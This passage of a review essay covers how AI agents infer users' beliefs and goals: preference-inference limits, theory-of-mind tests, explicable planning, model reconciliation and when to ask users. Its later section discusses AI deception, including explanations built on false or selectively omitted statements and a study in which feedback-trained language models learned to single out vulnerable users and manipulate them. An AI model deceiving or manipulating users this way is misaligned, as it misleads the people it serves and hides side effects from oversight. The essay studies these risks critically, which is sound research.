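The heating example allows only four explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without ruling anything out in advance. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns what she wants into what she does. The planner includes all her biases and errors. Even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation, any reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. She might, for example:

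- want nothing, and act as she does regardless;
- want to do exactly what she does at every moment, and never make a mistake;
- hate everything she does, and always choose the worst option.

Preferring simpler explanations probably wouldn't rule out these three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation must reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program that does only that. The three explanations add just a few lines to such a program. A sensible one must also specify how strong each of her biases is, so it is probably longer. An observer can also reverse both her wishes and her planner. The resulting explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour and is about as simple, but it has all her wishes backwards.

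They argue but do not prove that the sensible explanation is longer, and their results depend on a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward take little code. Even so, the reversed explanation shows that accurate predictions do not guarantee a correct account of someone's wishes.

In their poker example, Alice has a very strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has an even better hand. An observer who knew how she reached her decision could tell which explanation is right, but would need to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob's confidence.

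### Known goals, direct questions and shared assumptions

Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result depends on leaving open the planner, which is the rule by which wishes and beliefs produce behaviour. If researchers fix that rule, not every reward will fit the behaviour. This is a fair answer to the absurd explanations, but some ambiguity remains. The heating example uses a fixed rule, and two explanations still fit the user's first instruction equally well.

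Knowing a user's goal can help an agent infer what she believes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study that estimated how professional tennis players thought the direction of a serve affected their chance of winning. The researchers could do this because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win, and because they limited the beliefs they considered. Some of an agent's tasks also have obvious goals, such as when the billing programmer asks it to rename a function. But the agent can't tell from her request whether she thinks it can edit the tests.

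Even if the agent knows the user's beliefs, it may infer the wrong reward from her behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour identifies a reward only up to a "potential", which works like a bonus that the person gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. These bonuses don't change the best policy under the beliefs used to infer the reward, but they can change it when the agent applies the reward to the real situation, just as an agent rewarded for pressing the left heating switch would warm the wrong room.

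The agent could instead ask the user what she believes, as in the studies by Gong and Zhang and by Shaheen and colleagues. This takes little effort, but people can misjudge their own understanding. When playing without help, the Lunar Lander players rated their intuitive grasp of the game's physics at 4.58 out of 7 on average, but their agreement that they had avoided crashing averaged only 1.17. The designers must also know which beliefs to ask about. A questionnaire on a coding agent's abilities might cover dozens of tools but omit the agent's permission to edit test files.

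Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly infer each other's wishes and often agree about them. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Designers could build some of these assumptions into an agent, such as noisy-rational choice or Reddy and colleagues' assumption that beliefs resemble reality. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and that even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

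*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to reduce the need for assumptions about people's biases by learning the biases of simulated people in grid worlds. Rohin Shah, who worked on it, said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2020) that it seemed hard to specify every human bias by hand. With a learning algorithm, researchers don't have to list the biases, but the algorithm still needs some assumption to distinguish people's biases from what they want.

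### Language models as estimators of beliefs

Language models may already have absorbed many shared assumptions, because they learn from text in which people explain things and misunderstand each other. Researchers often test this with stories. In a typical one, a character puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, someone moves them, and the model has to predict where she will look. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) uses stories to test whether models can track how events change what different characters know. For theory-of-mind tasks, *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) has a model work out separately what a person observes, believes, intends and does.

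A good score shows that a model can distinguish a character's knowledge from its own. But the story's writer knows the right answer and includes all the evidence the model needs. The billing programmer's beliefs about her agent may come from a demonstration she saw last year or a colleague's complaint, neither of which appears in the conversation.

*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) tests reasoning about beliefs separately from using information about a user in replies. To train an assistant, the researchers show one model a simulated user's changing mental state and have it write replies. A second model learns to produce similar replies from the conversation alone. This is closer to what an agent needs, but the assistant can learn only about the mental states that the simulation includes. If no simulated user wrongly thinks that an agent can't edit tests, the assistant gets no practice with that mistake.

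The dialogue agent in *Don't Box Me In* (2026) estimates one belief that the user holds about it. Its instructions tell a language model to record "what the user believes the AI currently knows about them", and to write "unknown" on the first turn. The model also lists the user's possible hidden wishes, with its confidence and evidence for each, though the confidence scores are useful only if they match how often the model is right. Estimating the user's belief becomes a routine step in the conversation, but the estimate covers only what the user thinks the AI knows about them, not what they think it can do.

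A direct test would have a language model predict, from the conversation alone, what real users say they believe about the agent. The model should do better than a program that predicts the most common answer for every user. If it doesn't, it has learned what people generally believe but nothing about the individual user.

Even a correct estimate of the user's beliefs would not be enough to identify her goal reliably. The language models in Sikes and Sreedharan's experiments often missed the goal even when given those beliefs.

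### Beliefs that change and users who differ

The studies with people avoided the problem that users' beliefs change. Reddy and colleagues assumed that players' beliefs stayed the same, which they consider reasonable for people who have practised but still find a system hard to control. Gong and Zhang showed only seven demonstrations so that participants would learn little about the robot. Shaheen and colleagues never showed Elfie walking the planned route. In ordinary use, people see results, and a programmer who discovers that the agent edited the tests will probably change her mind about it at once.

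*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula that allows for this. In simplified form:

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(first beliefs) × P(each action | goal, beliefs at the time) × P(each new belief | what she saw)

The last term lets the observer revise, after every event, its estimate of what the person believes. When the researchers apply the formula, however, they assume that the person knows her environment perfectly, so they don't test it on false beliefs.

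The heating example shows how an outdated estimate can mislead the robot. After the morning in the study, the robot is 90 per cent sure that the user has the switches mixed up. Suppose it follows her next instruction literally and heats the wrong room, and that half of all users would notice and learn from this. The chance that she is still confused falls to about 45 per cent. If she then says "left", the robot should put the chance that she wants the bedroom warm at 46 per cent, but with the old estimate it would put it at 82 per cent.

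Users also differ from one another. Reddy and colleagues trained each player's assistant on data from earlier players and found that the player's own data led to the same estimate. Using other players' data worked for 12 people learning one game, whose errors were mostly due to its speed. Using other people's data is less likely to work for coding agents, because some users trust them too much and others write pages of restrictions. If half of all programmers know that an agent can edit tests and half think it can't, an estimate that averages their beliefs will be wrong for all of them.

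*Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that a system keep several explanations of a user's behaviour and revise them as evidence arrives. In the heating example, the robot would keep both leading explanations, each with a probability of 45 per cent, and would not commit to either on the first evening.

### How many levels of belief to model

A user also has beliefs about what the agent believes about her. The programmer might leave out the rule for due dates because she explained it last week and assumes the agent remembers. If the agent keeps no record of earlier conversations, it may conclude that she doesn't care which rule it uses, unless it considers what she thinks it knows about her.

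Beliefs can have further levels, such as what the user thinks the agent thinks she expects of it. Qian and colleagues note that social reasoning often requires such nested beliefs. However, each level is another opportunity for error. If an agent is right about each level 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right about both of two levels 64 per cent of the time and all of three levels only 51 per cent.

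There is little evidence that modelling deeper levels of belief helps. Milli and Dragan's robot that assumed people were teaching it did no better than the one that didn't assume this. It seems sensible to start by modelling what the user thinks the agent can and will do. If the agent has a memory, or the user refers to something she told it before, the model should also include what she thinks it knows about her. A further level is worth modelling only if it would change how the agent interprets her words.

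### When a wrong model is worse than none

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) offers some reassurance about small errors. In some of its simulations, a person underestimated how often her moves would go wrong, while the algorithm assumed she understood the risk. The error in the inferred reward was small when the assumed beliefs led to nearly the same behaviour as her real ones, and it grew as the behaviours diverged.

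With the heating switches, the robot either follows an instruction or reverses it, so it cannot be only slightly wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 users have the switches mixed up and that users make no other mistakes. A robot with no user model follows every instruction and heats the wrong room for those 10. A second robot has a model that correctly identifies whether a user is confused 80 per cent of the time, and it reverses the instruction whenever the model classifies her as confused.

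| | Wrong room for confused users | Wrong room for other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user model | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 |
| User model that is right 80% of the time | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 20 |

The model helps 8 people and harms 18. A more careful robot would recognize that only 8 of the 26 users identified as confused really are, so it would still follow the instructions of all 26 or check with them first. If half of all users had the switches mixed up, the same model would reduce the number of wrong rooms from 50 to 20.

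High overall accuracy can also mislead. A program that always answered "not confused" would be right for 90 of the 100 users, but it would help none of the 10 who needed it. Designers therefore need to know how common a false belief is, how often their model detects it, and how often the model attributes it to someone who doesn't hold it.

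## Meeting expectations, correcting them or asking

An agent that knows its user has a false belief about it can behave as she expects, reach the outcome she expects in another way, correct her belief, or ask her before acting. The best choice depends on the drawbacks of each response and on how likely she is to object to something she did not foresee.

### One job and four responses

Suppose the fault in the billing program has put wrong due dates on 40 stored invoices, and the programmer asks the agent to correct them. She thinks it has no access to the database, so she expects it to open each invoice in the billing program, which takes 32 minutes in all. But the agent can change the database directly in 2 minutes. The billing program logs only the changes made through it, so a direct change leaves no record. If she needs the log for an audit, a direct change takes another 100 minutes to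 put right.

Let p be the probability that she needs the log. All these numbers are invented, and a minute of waiting counts the same as a minute of work.

- Behaving as she expects costs 32 minutes, whether or not she needs the log.
- Changing the database without telling her costs 2 + 100p.
- Correcting her belief means telling her about the direct method and its missing log, then going ahead. She spends 5 minutes on the message. If she needs the log, she has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the agent in time, and it then takes 30 minutes longer. The cost is 5 + 2 + p × (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 100), or 7 + 58p.
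- Asking her and waiting for the answer costs 12 minutes, after which the agent always uses the right method. The cost is 12 + 2 + 30p, or 14 + 30p.

| Chance that she needs the log | Behave as expected | Use the database silently | Correct her belief | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | **7** | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| 20% | 32 | 22 | **18.6** | 20 |
| 40% | 32 | 42 | 30.2 | **26** |
| 80% | **32** | 82 | 53.4 | 38 |

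Acting silently is best when p is below about 12 per cent, correcting her from there to 25 per cent, and asking from 25 to 60 per cent. Above 60 per cent, doing what she expects is best. Higher stakes widen the range in which asking is best. If a missing log wasted 1,000 minutes, that range would run from about 2 per cent to 60 per cent.

### Behaving as the user expects

In explicable planning, an agent accepts some extra work so that its behaviour makes sense to the person watching. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot told to darken a bright room. It could lower the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If it can't move around easily, breaking the bulbs may cost it the least effort. The robot should instead look for the plan π with the lowest value of

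cost of π + α × distance between π and the plan the user expects

The number α sets how much effort the robot will spend to avoid surprising her. At α = 0, it breaks the bulbs.

The robot can't see the plan she expects, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance from examples. People watch a plan and label each action with the task it seems to serve, such as collecting or storing something. They leave an action unlabelled if they can't tell what it is for. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. A program learns to predict the labels, and the planner uses these predictions to choose between plans.

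*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* distinguishes explicable behaviour, which follows one of the plans a user expects, from predictable behaviour, which makes the agent's next actions easy to anticipate. When Zhang and colleagues set their planner to favour predictability in simulation, its plans became both more explicable and more predictable, and their average length rose only from 23.1 to 24.6 steps.

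They also showed 13 people videos of a robot building towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy but looked the same as the light ones, so the robot's most efficient plan could include moves that seemed pointless. Participants could connect 77.8 per cent of the actions in the most efficient plans with building a tower, compared with 97.3 per cent in the explicable plans. On average, they rated the most efficient plans 6.92 out of 10 for ease of understanding and the explicable plans 9.65.

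The researchers chose towers for which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in everyday work. The participants only observed, so their ratings show that they understood the explicable plans, but not that they would have chosen them. In one of these plans, the robot lifted a heavy block only because people could not see that it was heavy, and marking the heavy blocks might have been better for everyone.

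### Correcting the user's belief

An agent can also keep its plan and change what the user believes. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model of the agent. The corrections must make the plan the best one in her model. If they only made it possible, she could still wonder why the agent had not chosen a better plan.

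Their example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block across a room, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A user who knows none of this sees no reason for the tuck. The algorithm looks for the smallest explanation in four steps:

1. It starts with the user's model and the robot's plan.
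2. It changes one item in her model to match the robot's.
3. It works out whether the robot's plan is now the best one in the changed model.
4. If not, it tries other changes, then larger combinations, until the plan is the best.

Fetch's plan makes sense to the user once she learns that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked. But this explanation stops working if she later learns that Fetch must also lower its torso to move. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so the plan now looks impossible to her. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever else she learns about the robot's model.

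The search is slow because every changed model is a new planning problem. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, timed a related search on six problems. It took 1 to 45 seconds when there were two differences between the models, and 53 seconds to 93 minutes when there were ten.

Their search can also mix the two approaches, by choosing a plan and an explanation together. It minimises

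number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan to the agent

In the paper's example, a robot in a collapsed building can take its shortest route and explain three changes to the map, or clear some rubble and explain only one. Across the test problems, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. The averages were 8.5 and 1 for compromise plans, and 16 and 0 for fully explicable plans. If these averages described a single problem, the three totals would be 2.5, 1 + 3α and 10.5α. The robot should then do what the user expects if α is below about 0.13, compromise if α is between 0.13 and 0.5, and explain its best plan if α is higher.

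Tests with people are encouraging but narrow. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 22 people to explain a robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map. Those who could say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those asked to say as little as possible mostly gave the smallest set of corrections that made the route look best, as the algorithm would.

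Another 27 people judged whether a robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Most who asked for an explanation answered correctly. People asked less often when the route was the best on their own map, but still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the penalties, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of finding the best route unaided.

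The researchers knew what these participants believed because they had supplied the outdated maps. A coding agent has only an estimate of its user's beliefs, so it may correct a mistake she never made. The method also assumes the agent's model is correct, so any error in that model would pass into the user's. Sometimes more than one set of corrections is the smallest possible. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

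### Asking before acting

Explicable planning and model reconciliation both assume that the agent already knows the goal. They deal with how its behaviour looks to the user, but the choice in the invoice case depends on whether she needs the log. If the agent doesn't know whether she does, it can't find out by choosing a plan that looks familiar to her or by giving her a convincing explanation.

The professionals in Petridis and colleagues' study wanted an AI to question their goals, point out ambiguities and push back on unclear requests before starting work. The researchers suggest that the AI could produce rough drafts, do a test run of the whole job, and check in with the user at ambiguities and milestones. The billing agent could correct one invoice directly and show the programmer the result. This would help only if the programmer also saw the empty log, because the corrected date would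 look the same either way.

The calculation for the invoices assumes that she reads the question and answers it correctly. That becomes less likely as the agent asks more questions, so it should ask only when the answer could change what it does.

### Whether expectations are the right target

So far, the agent has tried to give the user what she expects or to explain why it won't. But people's expectations don't always match what they want.

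A user who underestimates an agent may expect too little of it. Suppose the programmer expects the agent to correct 40 invoices, and it finds the same wrong dates on 12 more that she did not know about. An agent that aims only to meet her expectations will stop at 40. She might be delighted if it corrected all 52, but the other 12 might belong to customers who are disputing their bills, and changing those could cause trouble. Her expectations can't determine whether the agent should correct the 12 invoices, because she never thought about them.

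She may also expect something harmful, for example that the agent will move due dates into the past so that customers owe late fees. Mechergui and Sreedharan's methods would help her do this, because the methods consider only the user's wishes. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) compares several possible targets for alignment and points out that people's intentions can be misinformed or unethical. An agent could instead do what its user would want if she were rational and informed, but someone would then have to decide how to correct the preferences she shows. Shen and colleagues prefer to align systems with values, which leaves open whose values to choose.

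Defenders of expectation-based methods can reply that expectations are only evidence of what the user wants. This reply works well when the user chose an instruction because she liked the result she foresaw. It also explains why the agent should ask about a conflict instead of trying to match every detail she imagined.

The reply fails when the programmer expects something she only tolerates. Suppose she thinks the billing program has to email a customer whenever a due date changes. She dislikes the emails but considers them unavoidable. In her model, every way of correcting the dates sends 40 emails, so expectation alignment would list "customers emailed" as a state to reach. If the agent can both correct the dates and send the emails, it will find no conflict in its lists and will send them without asking, even if it could easily have turned them off.

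Designers could have the agent ask about any expected event that isn't part of the instruction and that it could avoid. The agent would then ask about the emails, but it would also ask many of the questions that these methods are meant to spare users.

### Winning approval by changing the user

An agent that models its user's beliefs can also work out how to change them to suit its own goals. Zhang and colleagues note that their planner could produce deliberately confusing behaviour if it minimised explicability instead of maximising it, and suggest this could be useful against an enemy. Kambhampati gives a gentler example, a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily.

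Model reconciliation makes such lies easy to produce. The algorithm normally allows only corrections that agree with the agent's own model. Without that restriction, it could use a false statement whenever this made the explanation shorter. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a rescuer whose teammate asks why he is taking a roundabout route. The true explanation involves rubble in several places, but the rescuer could satisfy the teammate at once by falsely saying that one door is blocked.

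They asked 147 online participants to judge this lie and other ways of misleading a teammate for the good of the team. Many participants were clearly for or against, and few were in between. About 60 per cent approved of the lie about the door when the teammate was a robot. Support fell if a human teammate would find out, but not if a robot would. Participants judged deceiving a human much the same whether a person or a robot did it.

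The survey doesn't show that users would accept being deceived, because participants judged either their own behaviour towards a teammate or a robot's behaviour towards somebody else. Chakraborti and Kambhampati observe that support has declined for doctors withholding bad news to help a patient recover, and that people's dealings with machines generally lack the well-understood roles of doctor and patient. They also question what it would mean to consent to being deceived. A programmer who discovers that an agent has lied once has reason to distrust its later explanations, including true ones.

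A ban on false statements is not enough, because an agent can mislead by choosing what to explain. Suppose the billing agent knows that its user cares about speed and has not been told about the log. To make its plan look best to her, it only has to say that it can use the database, which is 16 times faster. The search for the smallest explanation would stop there, and the explanation would leave out the missing log. Designers who want users to be able to object need to include in the explanation any side effects that users might care about, even when the plan looks right without mentioning them.

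Expectation alignment offers some protection against deception because it requires the agent to meet the user's expectations in its own model of the situation. Suppose the programmer expects every change to appear in the log. If the agent changes the database directly and convinces her that the log is complete, the change is still missing from the log. The plan therefore still fails in the agent's own model, and the agent gains nothing by lying.

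This protection has gaps. If the agent persuades her beforehand that she doesn't need a log, the expectation disappears and the direct method passes. If one condition is that she is satisfied, the agent can meet it by reassuring her. It could also ask whether it must "log trivial date changes", wording that makes her more likely to say no. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm gains nothing from a particular answer, but a system also trained to finish jobs quickly might learn to ask this way.

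Training on approval has no such protection, since changing the user's mind earns the same reward as doing good work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and treated the others properly. That makes the problem easy to miss. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of including no vulnerable ones. Real users may respond differently from simulated ones, but the result shows that a system can learn whom it can manipulate even if nobody deliberately builds a user model.

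An agent can also change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to include a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, all of which the agent's actions can alter. In their example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total after n steps is

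−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

From the third step onwards, an agent that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them does better by converting him.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it would also discourage him from changing them. If he believed in conspiracy theories from the start, the agent would keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each one either encouraged influence that people might object to or was too cautious, often so cautious that the agent should do nothing.

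Freezing the programmer's expectations when she gives an instruction has the same drawback. If she learns that the auditors keep their own records, she may reasonably stop caring about the log. A truthful correction from the agent can also change what she wants, and this too is influence in Carroll and colleagues' mathematics. They argue that it may not be possible to tell which influences are legitimate from the formal description of a case. Designers have to decide that on other grounds, such as whether the agent told her the truth and included the facts that count against its plan.

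### Privacy

To choose between these responses, an agent needs a record of what its user misunderstands. Over time, the record would also show which reports she checks, which warnings she ignores and how easily she changes her mind. An employer could use it to assess her, and a seller or a thief could use it to decide how to approach her. Williams and Carroll's models had to learn to identify which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, but a stored record might already list them.

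Designers can limit an agent's record of its user to beliefs that affect the current job, and delete the record afterwards. An agent that corrects invoices, for example, needs to record whether the programmer thinks it can reach the database, but not whether she is gullible. Once the record is deleted, the agent may have to ask the same question again next month.

Showing the user the record would help with both privacy and accuracy. If the agent displays "you may think I can't reach the database", she can correct or remove the entry. But if it displayed dozens of such guesses, she would have another document to check.

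### Teaching users about the system

Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers and concluded that research too often treats alignment as a one-time process of adapting AI to people. They propose two-way alignment, in which people also learn to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. McKinlay and colleagues add that alignment has to manage the cognitive limits of both people and agents.

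The invoice case shows why teaching can be worthwhile. When there is an 80 per cent chance that the programmer needs the log, behaving as she expects is the quickest option for a single job, at 32 minutes, or 320 minutes for ten such jobs. If the agent instead explains the direct method when it asks about the first job, that job takes 38 minutes. She can then say in each later instruction whether she needs the log, which reduces the average time for each of the other nine jobs to 2 + 0.8 × 30, or 26 minutes. The total is 272 minutes, and the explanation saves time overall from the third job onwards.

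This assumes that she remembers what she learned and that it stays true. After a software update, she may have to learn it again. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot with new abilities could reveal them gradually and otherwise keep to its old behaviour, to avoid alarming its user. That spreads out the learning but delays the benefits of the update.

A stronger objection is that two-way alignment shifts work and blame from developers to users. Once a company has explained that direct changes leave no record, it can treat a missing log as the programmer's mistake. Shen and colleagues' version does include helping people to criticise AI systems rather than simply accept whatever developers release, but users who notice a problem usually can't fix it.

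Teaching users can also take more time than changing the system. If 1,000 users each spend 5 minutes learning about the missing log, that adds up to about 83 hours. A developer might need only a few days to make direct changes appear in the log as well. The agent could then use the faster method for everyone, whether or not they knew it had access to the database.
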